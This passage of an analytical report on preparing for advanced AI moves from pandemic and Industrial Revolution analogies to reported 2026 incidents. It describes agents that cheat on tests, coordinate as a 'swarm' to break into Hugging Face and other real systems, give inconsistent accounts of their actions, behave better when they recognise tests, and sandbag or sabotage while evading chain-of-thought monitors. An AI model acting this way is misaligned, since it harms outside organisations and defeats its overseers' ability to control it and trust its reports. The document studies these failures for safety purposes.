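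In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) studied infections and deaths in 177 countries up to September 2021. They used estimates that allow for missing records and adjusted them for conditions that governments can't quickly change, such as age, season, altitude and income. They then tested whether the adjusted estimates correlated with measures of preparedness, medical capacity, politics and trust.

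The Global Health Security Index, a similar assessment by the World Health Organization (WHO), and measures of medical capacity all failed to predict how many people caught COVID-19 or how many of those infected died. Countries where more people trusted the government, or one another, had fewer infections. Bollyky and colleagues calculate that, if the relationship is causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in government would have prevented about 13 percent of infections worldwide. Doing the same for trust in other people would have prevented about 40 percent.

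It is uncertain whether trust itself reduced infections. The study compares whole countries at one time, and trusting countries also tend to be less corrupt and more equal. The trust surveys took place between 2017 and 2021, so some answers may reflect how well a government had already handled the pandemic. The study left most of the variation in infections unexplained. It also found no clear relationship between trust and the chance of dying once infected, which makes sense if trust mainly makes people more willing to keep their distance or get vaccinated.

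The infection estimates are very uncertain. For Afghanistan, the central estimate was 988 infections per 1,000 people, with a range from 507 to 1,111. (The figure can exceed 1,000 because people can catch the virus more than once.) Errors of that size could easily hide a real relationship between preparedness and infections.

*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) reached a more favourable conclusion about the index. It argues that earlier comparisons made well-prepared countries look worse because they counted their dead properly and had older populations. For each of 183 countries, the study divided estimated excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal times) by the number of deaths the country would have had if its people had died of COVID-19 at American rates for their age.

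Before the adjustment for age, countries with higher index scores had slightly more deaths, though the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance. After the adjustment, better-prepared countries tended to have fewer deaths, with a correlation of −0.39. After a further adjustment for income, a score 20 points higher was associated with a death ratio about 0.84 lower. This is a substantial difference, since the population-weighted average ratio was 1.79.

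But the result depends on whose estimates of excess deaths are right. Ledesma and colleagues found the relationship using figures from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, but it disappeared when they used estimates from the WHO or *The Economist*. They suspect that those estimates rely too heavily on reported deaths, which many countries undercounted. They may be right, but in the many countries without complete death records, every estimate comes partly from a statistical model. According to the GHS Index website, some of the researchers worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, one of the organizations that produce the index.

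Other studies support the idea that early comparisons were misleading. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, examined the larger European Union countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths per person. That correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, found that better-prepared countries kept more complete records, which made their pandemics look worse.

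This last point applies to AI. A company that monitors its models closely and publishes what it finds will report more incidents than one that doesn't look. Ranking companies by reported incidents may therefore put the most careful ones at the bottom.

Both large studies also give reasons to doubt that formal plans are enough. In the analysis by Ledesma and colleagues, the part of the index most strongly related to deaths was the "risk environment", which includes government effectiveness, inequality, infrastructure and public confidence. It was also the only part that still predicted deaths with the other two sets of estimates. The risk environment consists of general features of a society, much like Carlsmith's backdrop capacity, and no health ministry can create them in the year before a pandemic. The United States had laboratories and plans, but its states followed different policies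 and early rules delayed testing.

Unlike Ledesma and colleagues, Bollyky and colleagues found no significant relationship for government effectiveness or the risk-environment score. They measured infections and deaths per infection separately and adjusted for more background conditions, so their adjustments may have removed part of the relationship that Ledesma and colleagues found. The evidence is too weak to say how much either preparedness or trust would have reduced deaths.

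Public trust may also matter less for AI than for a virus. Stopping an infection requires millions of people to change their daily behavior, whereas stopping a dangerous training run might require the cooperation of only a few companies and governments. Trust could even do harm if people trusted a company whose safety claims were wrong. It would be more useful in an emergency that required everyone to act at once, for example by disconnecting infected computers.

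### Wages in the British Industrial Revolution

The steam engines and spinning machines of the Industrial Revolution sometimes maimed people or exploded, but they mostly did what their owners wanted. They therefore roughly illustrate the claim that aligned AI could still leave many people worse off.

In a 2009 paper, the economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per British worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 percent. He called this period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English factory workers in 1845. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent, so workers eventually shared in the growth, though someone who started work in 1790 would probably not have lived to see it.

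Allen thinks the pause was part of how the economy grew. New machines made capital more valuable, so profits rose faster than wages. Owners reinvested much of their profit, and after several decades there was enough capital for the demand for labour to push wages up. His model explains the change without assuming that employers were kinder in 1850 than in 1800.

Historians have argued about these wages for generations. In 1983, Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson estimated that real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850, which would make a pause in the later decades unlikely. In 1998, Charles Feinstein used new figures for earnings and prices and allowed for unemployment and family size. He concluded that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15 percent between the 1780s and the 1850s. Gregory Clark later published a price index that again suggested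 larger gains. Much of the disagreement is about what workers paid for food, rent and clothing, because small changes in those prices greatly affect real wages over several decades.

Nicholas Crafts challenged Allen's interpretation in 2022. He found that wages kept up with productivity fairly well when measured against the price of what workers produced, rather than what they bought, and that labour's share of national income changed little. Workers' living standards lagged partly because the things they bought became more expensive compared with the things they made. He also thought that slow productivity growth held wages back, so the machines may have done little for wages because they hadn't yet improved production enough.

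If Allen is right, a technology can work as intended and still leave most people waiting a lifetime for its benefits, but if Crafts is right, the period is weak evidence that machines took income away from labour. Either way, some workers did much worse than the averages suggest. Handloom weavers lost most of their income as power looms spread, and higher wages for other workers later in the century did not help them.

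We can't tell from this history how much workers would have gained from better preparation. Most working men could not vote until 1867 or later, and the law banned trade unions from 1799 to 1824. A fairer political system might have given workers more of the gains sooner. But if Allen is right that high profits paid for the investment that later raised wages, heavy taxes on profits could have delayed the recovery.

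Nineteenth-century factories still needed workers, and this is the most important difference from AI. In Allen's account, wages recovered because capital and labour were more productive together, so more machines eventually made workers more valuable. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to replace workers, and adding more of those systems wouldn't make workers more valuable. The end of Engels' pause is therefore no reason to think their scenario would correct itself.

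### Hazards that didn't plan

These comparisons are limited because an AI might plan against the people managing it, which cars, cyclones and viruses can't do. A virus can evolve to evade immunity, but it can't study a government's emergency plan and work around it. Hibbard's comparison of AI with nuclear power has the same weakness, since an AI, unlike a reactor, might behave better during an inspection.

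A safeguard can give less protection against deliberate attempts to get past it than against accidents. If 99 of a building's 100 doors are locked, someone who tries one door at random has a 1 percent chance of getting in, but someone who can try every door will certainly get in. Estimates such as Kahane's describe protection against accidents, which are more like the first visitor. A highly capable AI system trying to escape would be more like the second, so safeguards that had worked against thousands of ordinary faults might fail against it.

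Some of the older cases involved intelligent opposition from people. Drivers got around the buzzers in their cars, and scientists in a hurry used a DNA carrier before it was approved. People who manage AI will face the same behaviour from users and companies, whether or not the AI system also has aims of its own.

Societies also learned most of what they know about these hazards by failing repeatedly. More than 1.7 million people died in cars and light trucks in the United States between 1960 and 2012, and engineers learned which changes worked from records of many of those deaths. Bangladesh built an effective system only after two cyclones had killed hundreds of thousands of people. Asilomar is a partial exception. The scientists there acted before anyone was hurt, but they could still test their precautions on harmless strains.

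People could learn about AI in a similar way if failures came one at a time and were small enough to survive. They could not use the lessons of a failure that led to permanent loss of control. Weaker systems already provide some experience with survivable failures, but its value depends on whether more capable systems fail in similar ways and on how long people have to respond. In the sped-up version of the Cuban missile crisis, leaders had minutes to decide, and a fast intelligence explosion might also leave little time between failures.

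These differences matter most for a takeover by a highly capable machine. The older cases are a better guide to lost jobs, software faults or a badly run emergency response, where the differences matter much less.

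## How well safety built into AI systems has held

By late 2026, AI developers had some experience with survivable failures. Researchers had removed measurable faults from AI models and kept dangerous knowledge out of them. But models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organizations' computers during tests, and the two companies struggled to work out why.

### Faults that tests can measure

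AI systems that speed up research on AI's abilities might also speed up research on its safety. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could find ways to train ten known faults out of other models. The faults included deception, flattery, seeking power and obeying disguised harmful requests.

Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open-weight model for about half an hour, and used the score to decide what to try next. A separate program scored each attempt, and the agents never saw the test questions.

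The score measures how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result a method closes, so a method that raises a model from 40 to 70 percent scores 50 percent. Chen and colleagues combined scores from several tests by taking their geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when the scores are uneven. A method that scores 81 percent on one test and 4 percent on another gets 18 percent overall, compared with an ordinary average of 42.5 percent.

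According to Anthropic, the agents improved the models on all ten faults, closing 26 to 96 percent of the gap. The best methods also worked on tests that the agents didn't know about and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose methods, and received ideas for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers had to submit their ideas without trying them out, while the agents learned from about 150 scored attempts per fault. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also makes the best attempt look better than it is. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

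The training may also have made the models less useful. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's scores for general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions, but their tests were so short that a score could fall by about 11 points without the method being rejected. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and five of them fell by 9.5 to 12 points. If those losses are real, they are an example of the alignment tax.

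In an intelligence explosion, each generation of AI might have to help align a more capable one. Chen and colleagues tried this by having Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5's training closed 65 percent of the alignment gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is encouraging, but the two models are only two points apart on Epoch AI's capability index, and the early version had already had some alignment training.

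The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method hoping for a luckier score. The researchers did not report any method from these attempts as a success. But the monitor that looked for cheating ran on the same model as the agents, so it may have missed some cases.

This method needs a test for the fault it is meant to fix. Nobody can write a test for a fault nobody has noticed, and a fault that appears only after days of work takes days to measure. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get. They didn't check whether the improvements would last through further training on other tasks.

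### Knowledge that a model never learned

Developers can't recall an open-weight model after they publish it, and users can retrain it to undo its safeguards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of such models from the start. They removed the roughly 8 percent of documents that contained at least two terms from a list connected with biological weapons, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest.

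The filtered models did much worse on questions about hazardous biology, and the researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The models also resisted relearning this material through 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed, whereas safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps.

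O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't many and that a determined attacker could run more. They think good training text would be harder to get than computing power. Filtering also does little if someone gives the model a document containing the missing facts, because the model can still use them.

Filtering training data seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing bad behaviour. In other experiments, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to prompt into misbehaving. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can learn a precise scientific fact only from the few documents that contain it, but needs no special knowledge to be rude or obey a harmful request. However, Tice and colleagues found that removing discussion of AI made their model choose misaligned actions less often, which complicates this explanation.

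The method is promising for current open-weight models, but it would probably be less effective in an intelligence explosion. A system that could do original biological research might rediscover what the filter had removed.

### Good behaviour during tests

A model's good behaviour in tests is reassuring only if it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two OpenAI models to reason, before starting a task, about rules against covert action, such as hiding a mistake or doing badly on purpose. Covert action fell from 13 to 0.4 percent of cases for one model, and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for the other.

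But after this training, the models wrote more often that they might be taking a test. A model took fewer covert actions when the researchers altered its reasoning to make it more aware of being tested, and more when they made it less aware. The researchers couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognizing the tests.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model takes covert action in 10 percent of the tasks it considers real and never in those it considers tests. If it recognizes half of the tests, researchers will measure a rate of 5 percent. If it learns to recognize 96 percent of them, they will measure 0.4 percent, although its behaviour in real use hasn't changed.

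Researchers can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic. In their experiments with larger models, Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that increased the models' awareness of being tested. Rejecting such methods helps only if the awareness shows in something researchers can measure.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the behaviour that led its agents to break into Hugging Face in July 2026 began in training about two months earlier. Some agents that were supposed to work alone started leaving messages for one another. OpenAI thinks this grew out of other training in which it wanted agents to cooperate. During one training run, agents also tried more often to cheat by probing the surrounding systems, and the training then reinforced these attempts.

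The July test measured how well the models could exploit security flaws, and OpenAI ran it with fewer safeguards than its released models have. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. The agents looked for solutions on other companies' systems instead of giving up.

Most of them had already found the right answer by cheating. Their messages show that they expected the scoring program to check how they got it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days to find the proper solution. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check this, and the attacks didn't raise their scores.

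The agents also influenced one another. Some abandoned their own tasks to gain access and collect information for the group, which they sometimes called a "swarm". One agent reasoned that it shouldn't harm a real company's systems, and paused. Another then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

People at OpenAI missed chances to stop this. One team noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't realize how serious these signs were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company didn't act on. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

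OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, so we can learn little from the incident about how well those safeguards protect ordinary users. But nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and a well-aligned model would have stopped without extra safeguards. The break-in is therefore strong evidence that OpenAI's training had not made these models safe. It is weaker evidence about where to put more effort, because better training, better isolation or a quicker response from OpenAI's staff might each have prevented the attack.

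Outsiders have checked only part of OpenAI's explanation. METR and Redwood Research, another independent safety organization, published their own analysis, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. The training that OpenAI thinks contributed to the behaviour came earlier. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to determine whether particular training runs caused such behaviour and whether a developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

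### What Anthropic could learn about its models' motives

Anthropic has described four incidents in which its models entered real systems without permission. All four happened during security tests built by the same outside company. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and the model then entered a security company's database.

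In its first account, in July 2026, Anthropic said that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. The models had written this in their reasoning. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what it wrote. It concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

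The investigators reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and changed what it could see. When there were clearer signs that the systems were real, it was more likely to mention possible harm but acted almost the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer output without the earlier events were much more likely to recognize that the output came from real systems.

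They also questioned the model afterwards. It gave inconsistent answers and was more willing to admit possible harm when they told it that no outside observer would see its reply. Measurements of its internal activity suggested that it might have been less sure than it claimed, but Anthropic considers this evidence weak.

The company that built the model had complete records and access to its internal workings, but could not establish what the model had believed. Its investigators concluded only that the model's actions were consistent with knowing that the systems were real. A government inspector with a few weeks and less access would probably learn less, which supports Yudkowsky's old doubt about inspectors.

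Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs that it was real with signs that it was simulated and had no permitted solution. When it built one after the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved this way about 30 percent of the time, but only after correctly stating that the exercise was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do in a real system.

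Such incidents appear to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as serious. But the search used Claude to review the suspicious records, and Claude might have accepted another Claude model's excuses.

### Reasoning that is harder to read

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Developers monitor this text for signs of bad intentions. This is useful even when people don't understand a model's internal workings, but only if the text reflects what the model is doing. Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile".

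When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary text.

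OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often. This could mean that Astra misbehaves less or that the monitors miss more. If the monitors caught 80 percent of Sol's misbehaviour but only 40 percent of Astra's, flags would halve even if both models misbehaved equally often. There is no evidence that detection fell that far in ordinary work, where nobody tells Astra to evade the monitors. But as models' reasoning becomes harder to read, a low number of flags becomes weaker evidence of good behaviour.

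Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers of the network repeatedly and so can do more reasoning without writing it down. Some safety experts were more concerned that competitors would take the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable. Such a standard would be a social measure to protect a technical safeguard that each company has commercial reasons to weaken.

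Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do. OpenAI's training had again fallen short, but this time the company found the problem before release.

### Safeguards that fail together

Since no single safeguard is reliable, developers use several. People often assume that these safeguards fail independently, and that assumption can be badly wrong.

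Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give an example of ten safeguards that each have a 10 percent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the safeguards always fail together, the chance is 10 percent, the same as with a single safeguard.

Real safeguards probably lie somewhere between these extremes. Suppose that some condition, such as a model that is very good at deceiving people, defeats every safeguard at once with probability *s*. Otherwise each safeguard fails independently with probability *q*. The chance that all *n* safeguards fail is then *s* + (1 − *s*)*q*ⁿ. The last column shows the results if *s* is 1 percent and *q* is about 9.1 percent, which again gives each safeguard a 10 percent chance of failing:

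| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a 1 percent shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.0% |

Adding more safeguards of the same kind after the third achieves almost nothing. At that point, halving the shared cause of failure would help far more than adding seven more safeguards.

To see how much current methods have in common, Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail. In their list, a technique might fail if:

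- it costs more than developers will pay
- AI's abilities become extreme or jump suddenly
- models learn to deceive early in training
- AI systems collude
- narrow training on bad examples makes a model misbehave widely
- checking work is not much easier than doing it
- a model applies its safety training in dangerous ways in new situations

| Technique | How it works | Conditions in which it might fail |
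|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training rewards the ones they prefer | 5 |
| AI feedback | An AI system does the rating, using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger system | 6 |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and adjust internal activity linked to ideas such as honesty | 2 |
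| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among AI systems, then trains them on the combined result | 2 |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own | 1, and 2 unclear |

The first three techniques are cheap and fit the way companies already train models, but they have nearly all the same weaknesses. Iterated amplification and Scientist AI have fewer weaknesses but are so costly that companies racing each other are unlikely to use them. The most promising affordable combination is debate with representation engineering, because their only shared weakness is that safety training may go wrong in new situations. However, nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading model.

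Dung and Mai acknowledge that these judgements are tentative. Their table also counts every weakness equally, although one likely and fatal weakness could matter more than five unlikely ones. For iterated amplification, the table shows no problems with deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both.

The incidents of 2026 provide more direct evidence. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they made the same mistake as the model and accepted that it was in a simulation. Other safeguards, which block dangerous actions as they happen, would have caught it.

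O'Brien and colleagues found something similar when they combined filtering with a method that disrupts a model's processing of dangerous subjects. This method made up for filtering's main weakness by keeping models from using dangerous facts in documents that people gave them. But none of the defences, alone or together, withstood an attack that both retrained the model and supplied such documents.

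Dung and Mai left governance and monitoring out of their comparison, but they consider such measures promising because they work so differently from training. A hospital's ability to run on paper records doesn't depend on any model's honesty, so it adds protection when alignment techniques fail together, even if it is less reliable than those techniques. Even someone who expects technical design to matter more therefore has a good reason to invest in societal preparation.

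### Whether safety is a property of the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that developers often mistakenly look for safety in the model itself, when whether its output does harm depends on how people use it. A salesperson and a fraudster may both ask for a persuasive business email and get the same text. The harmful part may be a link that the fraudster adds afterwards, which the model has no access to.

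To prevent such fraud through training, a developer would have to make the model refuse many innocent requests. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather put the main defences where the harm occurs, such as in email filters and web browsers. *Deep Ignorance* partly supports them, because its filtered model lacks dangerous knowledge on its own but can use that knowledge when someone connects it to a search engine.

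Their argument is less convincing for loss of control, which can happen without anyone intending harm. The testers at OpenAI and Anthropic wanted the models to stay within the tests. When Anthropic put different models through the same exercise, their willingness to do serious harm ranged from about 30 to 80 percent. The context was the same, so most of that difference must have come from the models.

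The models' behavior still depended on context. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target in its exercise. The model went ahead much less often when the investigators added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. Researchers at Anthropic have also found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents. A company could therefore test one copy of a model thoroughly and still be surprised by what many copies do together.

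For now, some models are more prone to escape control than others, but nobody can certify any model as safe in every setting. The setting also protects people only as long as they control it. The agents at OpenAI changed theirs by getting onto the internet and finding ways to cooperate. More capable systems can do this more easily, and their safety depends more on their own motives. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore applies best to people who misuse fairly weak models, and Yudkowsky's applies best to machines that no one can contain.

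### What Google DeepMind leaves to others

Even a company's own safety plan can show how much lies beyond technical design. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing harm on a scale that would affect all of humanity. It divides the risks into four kinds: misuse, in which a user makes AI do harm; misalignment, in which the AI knowingly does harm that its developer didn't intend; mistakes; and structural risks.

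Their programme covers only misuse and misalignment. They leave out mistakes because they expect ordinary engineering practices, such as testing and gradual release, to prevent the worst ones. They also leave out structural risks, which arise from the combined behaviour of many people, organizations or AI systems, because a developer can do little about them without new norms or institutions. The gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would be a structural risk.

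A coup by the developer's own leaders doesn't fit the programme well either. Shah and colleagues define both misuse and misalignment as harm that goes against the developer's intentions, so harm the developer intends is neither. They acknowledge that technical work is "only half of the picture" and needs effective governance, partly to keep competition from weakening safety standards.

Shah and colleagues also limit their programme to systems that match the top 1 percent of skilled adults at a wide range of mental tasks. They postpone work on new dangers from superintelligence and on systems whose goals drift over time. The programme therefore does not cover the most extreme cases in Yudkowsky's argument, although Shah and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to building superintelligent machines.

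They justify this limit by assuming that AI's general abilities won't make large sudden jumps as developers add computing power and research effort. Developers could then test each system, find out which of their assumptions were wrong, and correct them before building a much more capable one. Progress could still be very fast under this assumption, as long as it came in small enough steps. But developers also have to notice what is wrong at each step, and Anthropic's tests missed the faults in Mythos 5 until it had attacked real systems.

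## How well society has prepared so far

Google DeepMind's plan leaves structural risks to norms and institutions outside the company. In 2026, people had several chances to see how well such institutions work. British testers measured how soon dangerous abilities spread, software companies used powerful models to repair their code before attackers had similar models, and an AI agent broke into an Australian government website. Most of this evidence is about computer security, where AI's abilities grew fast enough to test people's preparations.

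### Adapting to AI that already exists

Most policies for advanced AI try to control which systems developers build or who can use them. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that such limits weaken as AI gets cheaper. In 2020, OpenAI spent an estimated $4.6 million or more on computing to train the language model GPT-3. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. A government that wanted to keep everyone's AI below a fixed level of ability would have to supervise ever smaller companies and eventually private citizens.

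Safeguards on individual models also have gaps. Some developers release models without them, users can cheaply remove them from open-weight models, and thieves may steal closed models. Stricter safeguards also block useful work. For example, a model that refuses all questions about virology can't help medical students with the subject any more than it can help terrorists.

Bernardi and colleagues therefore want people to put more effort into adaptation, which means reducing the harm from AI while taking its abilities and its spread as given. People can avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or remedy the damage. Imagine that a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping to steal designs and sell them to a foreign state:

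- To avoid the attack, the company makes its employees' contact details harder to find, and governments threaten such criminals with punishment.
- To defend against it, the company trains staff to spot fake emails and lets only a few people open sensitive files, with a colleague's approval.
- To remedy it, the company keeps false documents among the real ones, so that the buyer can't trust the stolen designs.

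No single measure has to be very good. Suppose AI makes such attacks ten times as common. If avoidance halves the number of attempts, defence cuts the success rate by 60 percent, and remedies halve the damage from each success, total damage returns to its old level, because 10 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.

The scheme helps people think of measures, but Bernardi and colleagues do not claim that the measures they list would work. It also fits loss of control less well. In their example, institutions hand more and more important decisions to AI because it seems cheaper or better. Governments could restrict automation until a system has proved trustworthy, require human approval for some decisions, and remove harmful AI systems from powerful positions. The last remedy works only if people still have the power to remove them. Bernardi and colleagues also list alignment as a defence, which means making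 AI act as people wish even where nobody can supervise it. So in the most extreme case, adaptation depends partly on technical design.

### The case for putting resilience first

Narayanan and Kapoor, who argued that safety is not a property of models, want governments to make resilience their main strategy. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) rejects "nonproliferation", their term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences, export controls and bans on open-weight models.

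Narayanan and Kapoor describe a dilemma about limiting the number of AI developers. If AI might become an uncontrollable superintelligence, having only a few developers helps because governments can watch them. But if the main danger is people using AI against one another, the same policy concentrates power and makes everyone depend on a few companies. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that evidence will settle which view is right. They also think estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe have no proper basis, because there is no record of similar events and no precise model.

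They therefore prefer policies that would help on either view, such as protecting the free press, hiring technical experts into government, requiring incident reports, and helping defenders adopt AI. They also support open models and several regulators instead of one, though they admit these could make a superintelligence harder to control.

Kapoor also objects that drastic measures restrict people because of harms that haven't happened, burden people who aren't responsible for those harms, and bypass the normal processes of government. Stephen Downes summarizes this argument on his website without agreeing with it. It is a serious objection to a halt like the one MIRI proposes, but governments can't wait for proof of a harm that would be permanent.

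The argument for resilience also assumes that change will be slow. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects AI to transform society "over decades" and thinks preparations for catastrophic risks are "on track". If software progress accelerated as Chan and colleagues calculate, people might have only one or two chances to try a response and correct it. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its effects.

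Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organizations to test AI in unimportant jobs before trusting it with important ones. They expect that if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its makers would immediately shut it down and redesign it. The incidents of 2026 are hard to reconcile with this. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face although nobody had trusted them with access, and OpenAI took weeks to notice that another agent had entered an Australian government portal. Still, neither break-in did catastrophic damage, and both led people to change their procedures.

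*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the website LessWrong, argues that AI may affect society gradually at first without being a normal technology. It suggests that the policy advice may still be right, but for the opposite reason. If AI is abnormal, defences have to keep up with unusually capable attackers. People who don't expect slow change can therefore still support resilience, though they have less reason to think it will be enough.

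### How long defenders have to prepare

The developer of a closed model can monitor its users, block dangerous requests and withdraw the model. Once an equally capable open-weight model is available, attackers can avoid these controls. Defenders with early access to the closed model have until then to prepare.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this window for cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, the hardest of which usually require someone with over ten years' experience. It also ran simulated attacks on company networks, including one with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours. It then looked for earlier closed models with similar results.

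In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks and one from almost seven months earlier in simulated attacks. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had lagged by six to ten months. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to improve their performance, so the real gap may be a little smaller.

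Other measurements give a similar or longer window. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, Barry puts the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, British and American government testers found that the open-weight model Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. But it beat GLM-5.2 and did not refuse to help with attacks.

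The window also depends on which ability attackers need. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that GLM-5.2 scored 39 percent in a test of finding one common kind of flaw, while the best Claude model tested scored 37 percent, so defenders had no lead on that task. But Drew Dennison, whose company ran the test, said no open-weight model was close to Claude Mythos at producing working attacks.

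In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 and recorded one of the largest jumps in AI ability it had measured. If open-weight models had stayed four to seven months behind, they would have matched these models between August and November. AISI warned against assuming this, because the earlier gaps didn't show whether open models could repeat such a large jump. Even on a longer estimate, defenders had only months to prepare.

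### What they did with early access

Anthropic tried to use that time by giving Mythos Preview to about 50 partners who maintain important software. In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company reported that after about a month they had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own systems. Anthropic also searched over a thousand open-source projects, many of which volunteers maintain. By 22 May, it had reached these figures for serious flaws in open-source code:

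| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated the flaw as serious | 6,202 |
| Security experts had checked it | 1,752 |
| They had confirmed that it was real | 1,587 |
| They had confirmed that it was both real and serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported it to the maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers had fixed it | 75 |

(Some flaws skipped the expert check because maintainers asked for reports directly.)

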